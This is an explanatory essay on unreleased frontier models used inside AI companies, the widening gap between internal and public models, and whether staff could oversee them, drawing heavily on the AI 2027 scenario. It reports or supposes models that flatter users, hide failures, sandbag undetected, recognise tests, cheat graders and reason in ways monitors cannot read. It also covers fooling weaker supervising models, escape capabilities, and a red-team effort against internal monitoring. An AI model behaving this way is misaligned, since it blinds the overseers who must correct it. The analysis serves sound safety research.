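# Secret frontier models inside AI companies and whether their developers could oversee them

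## What internal deployment is and how the argument runs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time they appear. Their staff usually start using a new model before customers do. They use it to write software, produce training data and do research on the next model. Researchers call this internal deployment.

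By November 2026 the practice was openly disputed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models. Neither company has announced such a stop. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week earlier.

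The dispute mixes up three questions that need different evidence: whether a company would withhold a model from the public, whether it could keep the model secret, and whether it could oversee the model, whether or not the model is secret. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

### From training to public release

OpenAI's GPT-4 is a convenient model to follow, because OpenAI disclosed how long it kept the model in-house.

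Engineers first train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions, and testers probe what it can do. Few people have access at this stage. The company then opens the model to its staff. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research. In a longer case from the same report, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. OpenAI used some of that time for safety research, so a long delay before release is not in itself a bad sign.

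The version of a model that staff use can differ a good deal from the one that customers get later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists differences in how the company configures the system, who has access and what they use it for. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, including those the public version would refuse. An internal research system might also be able to run code on the company's servers, which an outside user's chatbot cannot do. Stix and colleagues could not establish in 2025 how far companies go in granting such permissions, because of a lack of public evidence.

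After staff have used a model, companies often let selected customers or government testers see it or parts of its safeguards. Public release comes last, and most outsiders first learn what the model can do then, because companies tend to publish their test results at release or shortly afterwards. GPT-4 was in use for half a year before release, and the public could not follow that use.

This order does not always hold. Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model while the model was still unreleased. Outsiders have also learned of internal models from what the models did. Mills mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude, and the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

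### The terms, with a car maker as the example

*Internal deployment* means making a model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. A car maker does the same with a prototype when its engineers drive it between plants before any dealer has one.

The *internal–public gap* is the difference between the best model a company uses itself and the best model the public can use. The car maker could express its gap in time (the prototype is two years ahead of the showroom) or in capability (the prototype goes a third further on a tank). For AI, GPT-4's six months is a gap in time. To measure a gap in capability, Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart of Anthropic's internal and public models. The chart was made by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Brinton calculated the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026. It averaged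 about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 allowing for the period when the public model Fable was rolled back. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, so the figure leaves out any time when only a small team had access.

*Withholding* means using a model internally without releasing it, whether or not anyone outside the company knows about it. A car maker that shows a prototype at a motor show but doesn't sell it is withholding the car without keeping it secret. *Secrecy* means hiding from outsiders that a model exists, what it can do or how the company uses it. A car maker that camouflages its prototype and bans cameras from the test track is practising secrecy, even if the car goes on sale next spring.

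*Oversight* is the ability of responsible people to learn what a model is doing, judge it and stop it in time. A test driver similarly needs an accurate speedometer, enough experience to know when the car is going too fast for a bend, and brakes that can slow it before the bend. *Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims or follows rules other than those its developers intended. Suppose the car's lane-keeping software has learned to follow a seam in the tarmac, which ran beside the painted line on every test track. The software passes every test, and the fault appears on the first road where the seam and the line diverge.

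In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) broaden the first of these definitions to include any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. They rightly point out that a released model that writes its successor's training code can do the same damage there as an unreleased one. The narrow definition suits questions about the gap between internal and public models, since a gap requires a model that the public lacks, but the wider one often suits questions about oversight better.

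### The argument in five steps

Several writers have set out versions of the worry about secret frontier models. Reduced to its parts, it is a chain.

1. Companies use their best models internally first. In a weak sense this is trivially true, because somebody has to try a model out before selling it. The stronger claim is that companies will have growing reasons to prolong the stay. Stix and colleagues give two. A model that can do the work of AI researchers replaces the scarcest labour a company has, and a company that expects the winner to take the whole market has little wish to let rivals buy access to its best system. Revenue pulls the other way, since customers do not pay for a model they cannot use. If companies went on releasing each model within weeks of giving it to staff, even as the models became good at research, the stronger claim would look wrong.

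2. Those models speed up the making of their successors. The usual measure comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario of the coming years. Their *AI R&D progress multiplier* states how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than without it: at 1.5, one week brings as much progress as a week and a half would have brought otherwise. It covers better algorithms only, which the scenario's authors put at about half of all AI progress (the rest comes from more computing power), so a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the overall pace by something like a quarter. It also includes the time that experiments take to run. That makes it a stricter measure than personal productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity with Mythos Preview, as Charnock and colleagues note, but a researcher who writes code four times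 faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. A multiplier that stayed close to 1 while staff reported large gains at their own desks would count heavily against this step.

3. The gap widens. This can happen without anyone deciding to hold more back. Say a company always releases a model six months after its staff get it. If its models improve by 10 points a year on some index, the public is 5 points behind. Double the pace, keep the six months, and the public is 10 points behind. A reply in the comments on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point from the user's side: progress would look continuous inside the companies and come in jumps outside. Brinton's 5 points is an average over seven months and cannot show a trend. Later readings could, and a gap that held steady or shrank while research inside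 the company sped up would break the chain here.

4. Output outgrows what staff can check. Stix and colleagues described review by a human engineer as the best practice for AI-written code, and warned that the code might come too fast for it. If a model's output grows tenfold and the number of reviewers does not, the reviewers have to skim, take samples or hand the checking to another model. With ordinary errors this is a quality problem. With a misaligned model it is worse, because the faults need not fall at random: Charnock and colleagues list manipulated safety research, weaknesses planted in code and poisoned training data for the next model. The figures that would test this step are mostly ones that companies hold, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how long models run without human steering. Deliberate attacks on the safeguards are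 another source. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The result cuts both ways, since the monitoring had holes and an outsider with access found them fairly quickly. Reviewers and monitors that kept catching planted faults at the same rate as the volume of work rose would be good evidence against the step.

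5. Outsiders who might object do not know. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by one of the authors of *AI 2027*, predicts that the leaders of a project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) will try to keep it quiet for longer. They would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and a forced halt. They would also need fewer people in the know than earlier secret technology projects did, because the AI does much of the research, and the company could confine knowledge of it to a *silo*, a small group with permission to know. Few outside checks would fill the hole. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that the risks of use before release lie largely beyond current external assurance, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats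 it as an open question whether the EU's main AI law covers such use at all.

The fifth step attracts the most objections. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* defends the possibility of a hidden intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so fast that progress feeds on itself, but it also collects reasons for doubt. Companies may need many customers to train powerful models. Foreign intelligence services would probably find out. Employees leak, and have more reason to as the stakes rise and more of them know. Data centres and their power supply are hard to hide. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because a satellite photograph of a data centre shows the building but not the model running inside. Leaks are a more serious obstacle to secrecy. The accounts that Mills collected, for instance, revealed that stronger models existed, but they gave little detail about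 what the models could do, and outsiders need some of that detail to raise specific objections.

### Bostrom on hidden projects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question of secrecy in *Superintelligence* (2014), before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He asked whether governments would see an intelligence explosion coming. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for signs of one at the time, but Bostrom expected this to change once respected scientists thought superintelligence might be close. A state might then promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress.

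Bostrom thought the difficulty of watching AI projects would depend on the purpose of the monitoring. A state that only wants to track the leading project can watch the few with the most resources. A state that wants to prevent all AI research has to watch many small groups and individuals, since he believed this research required only a personal computer. A project designed to be secret from the start could pass as ordinary software development until someone skilled read its code, and he did not rule out a complete intelligence failure.

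Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, finds the passage politically naive because it assumes that technology firms are not already bound up with national security. That is a fair criticism of its starting point, but close ties to a company do not guarantee that officials understand its newest model, and those who do may be inside the silo themselves. The cost of computing has changed the problem more, because frontier models now depend on enormous data centres. This puts their makers in Bostrom's easier category of a few rich, well-known projects, although the progress of the latest model inside one of them might stay hidden.

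### What a scenario can establish

A forecast gives a probability, or a range of dates, for an event, while a scenario describes one course of events in detail. *AI 2027* combines elements of both, aiming for predictive accuracy but also describing itself as one of many possible futures. The team wrote it period by period, each following from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This is a sensible way to check whether a chain of events is coherent, because someone who plays the rival company or the government in an exercise can object that nobody in that position would act as the story requires.

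AI 2027 is a poor guide to how likely its chain of events is. When it was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. They describe their account as much less certain beyond 2026 and think the advances they place in 2027 could plausibly come up to about five times slower or faster.

Another reason for caution is that all five steps above have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). At 60% a step, it would be about 8%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a detailed story can feel more probable than it is, since each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Still, a low probability for this chain does not mean a low probability of the harm at its end, because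 staff could also lose oversight of a model that the public uses, with no secrecy involved.

Setting the argument out as a chain of steps shows where a rule could interrupt it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to give the public access to the model during the wait. Amodei's rule would delay the second step but let the company keep the model to itself, while Patel's addition would also address the gap and the secrecy. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their internal research, but concedes that this would not be enough on its own to control the pace. Under either Patel's rule or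 Brinton's, a company that judged a model too dangerous to release could not use it to build the next one.

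## How large the gap becomes in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story follows OpenBrain, an American company invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its rivals start out three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models primarily to help with AI research, because it expects to pull ahead by automating its own work. *AI 2027* gives dates and speeds for OpenBrain's models, so readers can work out how far the public falls behind and consider whether the speeds are realistic.

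### What OpenBrain releases and what it keeps

Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain behaves much like a real AI company. It finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025, uses the model for its own research, and releases it in early 2026 after competitors have caught up with its older public model. In late 2026 it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1. From January 2027, it keeps its best models inside the company.

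The table ends in October 2027, when the story splits into two endings. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain's algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI help.

| Model | First internal use | Public release | Progress multiplier | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Early 2026 | 1.5 in early 2026, 2 by January 2027 | Everyone, after release |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | None | 3 | The silo, other US officials after a briefing in February, Chinese spies |
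| Agent-3 | March 2027 | None | 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August | The silo, the President and his advisers, and from August some allied governments |
| Agent-3-mini | No date given | July 2027 | None given | Outside testers a week before release, then everyone |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | None | About 50 | The silo, until a memo leaks in October |

Agent-3-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of Agent-3. OpenBrain releases it in July because rivals now sell models close to what OpenBrain had in January and are pushing for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. At the same time, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 but still better than OpenBrain's typical employee, so the public sees half a year of hidden progress in one week. A gap remains because OpenBrain keeps using the full Agent-3 for research and has Agent-4 by September.

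### The stated reason and the real one

When OpenBrain's safety team tests Agent-2, it finds that the model might be able to survive on its own if it escaped the company, by breaking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The tests don't establish whether it would try. OpenBrain cites such dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, but the narrator adds that the company really wants to focus on its own research.

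The annotated edition of *AI 2027* gives two mundane reasons why OpenBrain has not released Agent-2. Further training is still improving the model a great deal, so the company sees little reason to turn it into a product yet, and a few months often pass between internal results and a release anyway. A longer note describes how OpenBrain misuses a safety argument to justify telling the public less. Safety researchers had for years discussed automated AI research as the most important dangerous capability, mainly because using it internally could leave people unable to keep up.

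Outsiders could not tell from the lack of a release whether OpenBrain was acting out of fear or ambition, since either would lead it to withhold the model. Its internal use of the model would be better evidence, because a company that mainly feared an escape would presumably limit that too. By March 2027, OpenBrain has filled three huge data centres with copies of Agent-2 that produce training data day and night, and thousands of copies are doing research. The public in the story can see none of this.

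### Who is inside the silo

In AI 2027, only 250 people, not counting spies, know everything Agent-2 can do. Of these, 200 work at OpenBrain: 140 on making models more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on assessing dangerous capabilities, 10 on alignment (getting models to pursue the intended aims) and 10 as executives. The other 50 are officials from the White House, the Defense and Energy departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US AI Safety Institute.

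OpenBrain includes officials because the executive branch is by now the only body that could stop the company, and it might find out anyway and resent not having been told. OpenBrain does not worry about Congress or the courts, because they are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. The outsiders who know about Agent-2 are therefore people who want it for national security. Defense officials value its hacking ability, and a proposal to nationalise the company fails.

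In May OpenBrain's Defense Department contract requires security clearances for anyone working on its models. Most staff get theirs quickly, but the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers, the last group because it fears they might talk to outsiders. The models now do so much of the work that losing these people does the company little harm. This matters to the argument about secrecy because automation makes it easier to remove the employees most likely to object. By August the government is wiretapping the staff.

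The secrecy works much better against the public than against China. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and China steals Agent-2 in February. For the next several months a hostile government has a model that American voters and their representatives know little about.

America's allies also know little about OpenBrain's newest models. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, before deployment, but the agreement covered only models released outside the company. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2 or Agent-3, so it can withhold them without breaking the agreement. This loophole is easy to miss while a company releases every model it makes, because the institute eventually receives them all. The EU also lags because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence partners,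 including Britain, useful information and limited access to some copies of Agent-3 to build goodwill for a possible conflict.

### What six months of withholding is worth

Calendar months understate this kind of gap because OpenBrain is progressing faster than usual while the public waits. The multiplier converts calendar time into progress. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, takes as its baseline a project that uses no AI made after 2024 to improve its algorithms.

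Since algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, a multiplier of *m* speeds up that half and leaves the other half, computing power, at its usual pace:

overall pace = ½ × *m* + ½ × 1 = (*m* + 1) / 2

For example, at a multiplier of 3, AI as a whole improves twice as fast as it would without AI help. The scenario doesn't include a running total, but applying this formula to its multipliers from January to June 2027 gives one. In the table, an "ordinary month" is the amount of progress made in a month without AI help.

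| Period in 2027 | Multiplier | Overall pace | Ordinary months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| March to May | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| June | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Six months together | | | 17 |

OpenBrain withholds its best models for half a year, and in that time it makes progress that would ordinarily take nearly a year and a half. Almost a third of that progress happens in June.

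The result depends heavily on speed. With a multiplier of 1.5 throughout, the overall pace is 1.25, and the same six months amount to only 7.5 ordinary months. At that pace, OpenBrain would have to withhold its models for almost 14 months to reach the same 17 ordinary months. Outsiders who know only the two dates therefore cannot tell whether a company that keeps a model to itself for six months is opening a large gap.

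AI 2027 uses a rougher conversion that halves the multiplier, so a multiplier of 4 gives an overall pace of roughly 2, and a multiplier of 10 gives about 5. Halving would reduce the total to 14 months. It is reasonable for large multipliers but fails for small ones, since a multiplier of 1 (no help from AI) would give half the normal pace.

The numbers become extreme in the later months. August, at 25x, would equal 13 ordinary months, and September, at 50x, would equal more than 25. The calculation is least reliable for these months because it assumes that extra progress in algorithms stays as useful as ever when computing power has barely grown. AI 2027 also warns that a multiplier gives relative speed. If human researchers would reach the limits of a method after five to ten years, AI systems with a multiplier of 100 would reach them after 18 to 37 days. AI 2027 expects Agent-4 to run into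 such limits soon after it appears.

### Whether experiments would slow everything down

The obvious objection to a multiplier of 4 or 10 is that faster coding does not shorten the wait for experiments, which run on scarce chips. If coding takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half, an AI that wrote the code instantly would only double the pace. Instant coding would make the project five times as fast only if coding had taken 80% of the time.

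Kokotajlo and Lifland accept most of this. They consider a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They assume that it speeds up coding about a hundredfold, but estimate that research as a whole goes only five times faster. The scenario uses a slightly lower research multiplier of 4 for Agent-3, its first superhuman coder.

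Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the objection by arguing that faster coding lets a company get more out of its chips. The biggest gain comes from concentrating the chips. At present, a team that went from a fifth of the company's chips to all of them might go only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would stand idle or do unimportant work while the team wrote its next experiment. If writing the code took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and might go nearly five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this flexibility would make the whole company 1.5 to 3 times faster. They multiply this by 1.2 to 2 for running smaller experiments where possible, by another 1.2 to 2 for wasting fewer runs on bugs, and by 1.1 to 1.5 for designing experiments that test more at once. They also multiply by 0.8 to 1, because copies of one model share the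 same blind spots. Together, these factors come to about 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

The mechanism is plausible, and it answers the crude objection that chips are a fixed limit no amount of labour can loosen. The figures have much weaker support. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multiplier of 5 a guess, and their estimates give anything from 1.9, using the low end of every factor, to 18, using the high end. At 1.9, six months of withholding would be equivalent to just under nine ordinary months.

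AI 2027's method also works poorly when extended to a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can do all the mental work of AI research and not just the coding. The same kind of calculation gives a multiplier of 417, which AI 2027 rejects as too high, using 25 instead.

AI 2027 bases the 25 on small surveys. One calculation starts with researchers who work 30 times faster on the same number of chips, so each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. It uses an informal poll on how much a shortage of chips slows research to estimate that such a company would move about 7 times faster, then adjusts for having more and better researchers, which gives 26. The other calculation starts with five current or former employees of AI companies, who answered a similar question in March 2024 with figures between 1.5x and 20x, and arrives at 24. AI 2027 notes that the two results agree surprisingly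 well, but they are not fully independent. Both calculations multiply by the same 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, an estimate that rests on a survey of eight of the authors' friends.

### How fast AI research had become by 2026

In early 2026, AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. AI's effect on the speed of research was among the items that had fallen behind. The team estimated that this effect at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the story.

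Much of this shortfall came from correcting the scenario's starting estimate. METR's randomised trial found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that this result had not yet appeared when the scenario came out, so its estimate for early 2025 was too high. On the blog Second Thoughts, a commenter writing as one of the graders said that the 17% score for this item mostly reflects a changed view of how much AI was helping, and to a lesser degree a slower rate of improvement. The low score is therefore poor evidence that the speed-up had stopped growing.

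A later survey suggested the opposite of METR's trial. The median answer from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, since they concern different people, tools and kinds of work. They also differ in quality, because METR compared how long tasks took with and without AI, while Anthropic asked people for their impressions. Such impressions vary widely, and a reader of the grading pointed out that the range reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 30% to 700%. Even if the doubling is accurate, the graders expected AI research as a whole to speed up by much less, because computing power is limited.

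That result casts doubt on the gap calculation. AI 2027 has the multiplier reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026 and 3 a month later. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, but this does not resolve the doubt, because that figure too is for personal output.

Some of the team's other predictions did better. METR also estimates the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. By the graders' count, this length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the team's forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a steeper curve that the team had originally published by mistake. Models were learning to do longer tasks roughly on schedule while the estimated benefit to research was behind, so skill at coding tasks is evidently not a reliable measure of the speed of research.

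### Forecasts that moved both ways

The team changed its forecasts several times after publication. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model, in significant part because the team expected smaller research speed-ups before that point. The dates then moved earlier, with Kokotajlo changing his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

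Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead shortened the estimates slightly in August 2026, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their original model relied on METR's task lengths. They now added company revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. This was a sensible change. A comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had already argued that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's trend.

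AI Futures Project models the part of uplift above 1 as growing roughly exponentially while full automation is far off. If uplift stood at 1.5, one doubling of the extra 0.5 would raise it to 2, a second to 3 and a third to 5. If this is right, a modest speed-up today could become a large one fairly soon. But establishing a doubling time takes several good measurements, and the team has said it wishes it had better estimates of uplift.

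On 10 November 2026, AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecasters know the subject well and have shown that they will revise their dates in either direction, but this is a forecast, not a measurement of how fast any company's algorithms are improving. Early that year, the same team had guessed that even by the end of 2026 it would be difficult to be highly confident whether the takeoff (the run from automated coding to superintelligence) would begin in 2027.

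### The part played by rivals

Even if the multipliers were right, the 17 months would also depend on rivals, because the best public model may come from another company. In the scenario, rivals take until July 2027 to release models close to what OpenBrain had in January. Until then, customers have no better model to switch to, so OpenBrain loses little by selling its older models and keeping Agent-2 to itself.

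The graders found that the leading American AI companies were in reality only zero to two months apart, where the scenario had assumed three to nine. One of their readers speculated that customers were getting the best coding agents about a month after the staff did. If OpenBrain's rivals had been two months behind and had released their models promptly, the public would have had something like Agent-2 by March. Two months at 3x are worth four ordinary months of progress. From then on, OpenBrain would also have been selling an inferior product to customers who pay for much of its computing power.

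A small lead can grow, because the company with the best research model improves fastest. In the scenario, China has Agent-2 from February 2027 but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has too few chips. Close competition limits the gap only while competitors keep releasing their best models. If all the leading companies kept those models for research, customers could not get a better one elsewhere, and six months at the scenario's speeds would again equal 17 months of progress.

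## How staff lose oversight in AI 2027

OpenBrain's fast research also makes oversight harder inside the company, because staff have to judge work they no longer do themselves. In *AI 2027*, they gradually lose the ability to judge it between March and October 2027, through choices that mostly look sensible to the managers who make them.

### Work that takes longer to check than to do

By April 2027, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. In June, 250,000 copies of Agent-3 write, test and submit code on their own. The human researchers give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to follow the results. When they suggest an experiment, the AIs often reply that they tried it three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

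Checking can quickly fall behind output, as an invented example shows. Suppose a day's output takes one reviewer three days to check, and OpenBrain's checking team does the work of one full-time reviewer. The team can check a third of the output. If output grows tenfold, the same team can check only a thirtieth.

The team could at least choose at random which thirtieth of the work to read, so that a model could not predict the choice. The table gives the chance of finding at least one planted fault if the faults are scattered at random and reviewers recognise every fault in the work they read.

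| Faults in a day's output | Team checks a third | Team checks a thirtieth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 29% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 64% |

Random sampling is good at finding habits, such as a tendency to overstate results, but it often misses a single weakness in the code that trains the next model. The team might do better by reading the riskiest changes first. If 2% of the enlarged output touched training code or security, the team could check all of it in 0.6 days. But this would help OpenBrain less than it would help an ordinary software firm, because most of Agent-3's work goes into making better AI.

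OpenBrain also uses AI reviewers. In the example, an AI that read everything but recognised only a fifth of the hidden faults would have a 20% chance of catching any given fault, compared with the human team's 3%. But if it also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless work, the team would need a day and a half to check each day's false alarms. The 20% figure holds only if the faults are a random mix. A misaligned model that had learned what the reviewer overlooks could introduce only faults of that kind.

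A note in *AI 2027* estimates that a company could monitor a tenth of Agent-4's processing with 1% of its computing power, if the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power per token as Agent-4. That is true only if Agent-4 uses all of the company's chips. In June, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run the copies of Agent-3 that write its code, so a monitor that needs a tenth as much could cover all of their work with 0.6%. A shortage of chips is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the note suggests, and the harder problem is whether the monitor would understand what it was reading.

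### Older models as supervisors

In April OpenBrain has Agent-2 supervise Agent-3. This keeps the human monitors' workload manageable, but the supervisor is less capable than the model it watches. By September Agent-3 is supervising Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and can predict well what will look good to Agent-3.

OpenBrain could use a second copy of its newest model as the supervisor, but that copy might share the first one's faults or cover for them. An older model would be easier to trust, but the newest model could fool it more easily. OpenBrain partly addresses this by giving Agent-3 the same problem twice, wiping its memory and changing the framing in between. Agent-2, the older model, can notice that the two answers disagree even when it could not have worked out either of them.

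Cost widens the capability gap between the supervising model and the model it monitors. In the ending where OpenBrain presses on, its next model, Agent-5, is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4. Managers find it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. This gap also depends on how often a company trains a new model. If it trained one every month, each supervisor would be only slightly weaker than the model it monitored, but the company would still need some reason to trust the first supervisor.

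The research group EleutherAI describes oversight as a race. As AI improves, it gets better at both evading monitors and building them, and people depend on its help to keep up. If they fall behind, they lose that help too. This makes early mistakes especially damaging, as AI 2027 illustrates. Agent-3 isn't plotting against anyone and sincerely tries to align Agent-4, but like the staff, it has trouble telling a method that works from one that only seems to. OpenBrain has also trained Agent-3 on a great deal of research into making AI more capable but hardly any into alignment.

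### Reasoning that people cannot read

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, is one of the easiest ways to supervise it. AI 2027 mentions a real case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system, partly because it had written that it was going to. In the scenario, staff lose this source of evidence in March 2027, when OpenBrain gives Agent-3 a way of thinking without words, called *neuralese*.

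A conventional language model can carry its reasoning forward over many steps only by writing it down, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one holds log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information, about as much as one number inside the network. Neuralese instead feeds several thousand of those numbers back into the network at once, which might carry more than a thousand times as much information. The model can think for longer without writing anything down, but researchers have to ask it for a summary of its thoughts or try to decode the numbers.

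When it was published, *AI 2027* reported no known case of a leading company using neuralese in its best models. It attributed this to inefficient training, because a model that has to wait for each thought before starting the next cannot process a whole sentence in parallel. It expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. *AI 2027* also acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic". Several of the later mechanisms matter much less if staff can read what the model is thinking.

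OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is evidence against the more hopeful version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people and other models could learn less about its behaviour from its written reasoning. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to the model's system card (OpenAI's technical report on it), as quoted by the technology site The Stack, monitorability declined at most output lengths.

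These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but don't establish what it tends to do unprompted. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary text, and concluded that the risk might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less in its reasoning would also receive fewer flags.

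Astra still writes out reasoning that people can read, so it has not reached neuralese. According to Fortune (2026), it does use a looped architecture, in which the network passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts in that report were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Gizmodo noted that Pachocki had already co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring such reasoning valuable but "fragile". A standard would make sense because a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable while its rivals do not may fall behind them in performance.

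### Training that rewards looking honest

OpenBrain's safety team notices in April that Agent-3 flatters its users, hides failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it had sometimes invented data. The team sees fewer such incidents as training goes on, but can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

The uncertainty comes from the training. Graders can reward a statement for being true only if they can check it. Suppose they can check 70 of every 100 statements. A model that is honest in those 70 and tells graders what they want to hear in the other 30 scores as well on the 70 as a model that is always honest, and it may score better on the 30. Agent-3 ends up much like the model that is honest only where graders can check. It passes honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, but when asked for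 its political opinions it gives the view of educated elites, or the questioner's own view if it knows it.

Tests have a similar weakness if a model can recognise them. OpenBrain sets traps for its models, for example by telling a model that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. These traps are shorter and simpler than real work, so Agent-4 can spot them and behave well. Research by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025 suggests that this problem already exists. The researchers trained models not to act covertly, and covert behaviour in tests fell sharply. But the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour rarer, so some of the improvement might disappear outside tests. They could discover this because the models wrote down their suspicions, and they would have learned less from models whose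 reasoning was harder to read.

Anthropic has published more hopeful evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods and data to correct ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults while largely preserving the model's general ability. These methods also worked on a test that the AI systems had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from human researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

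Anthropic reported that its automated researchers closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's safety scores and perfect scores, depending on the fault. The automated researchers also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. As Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison is unfair to the humans because only the AI could test and revise its proposals.

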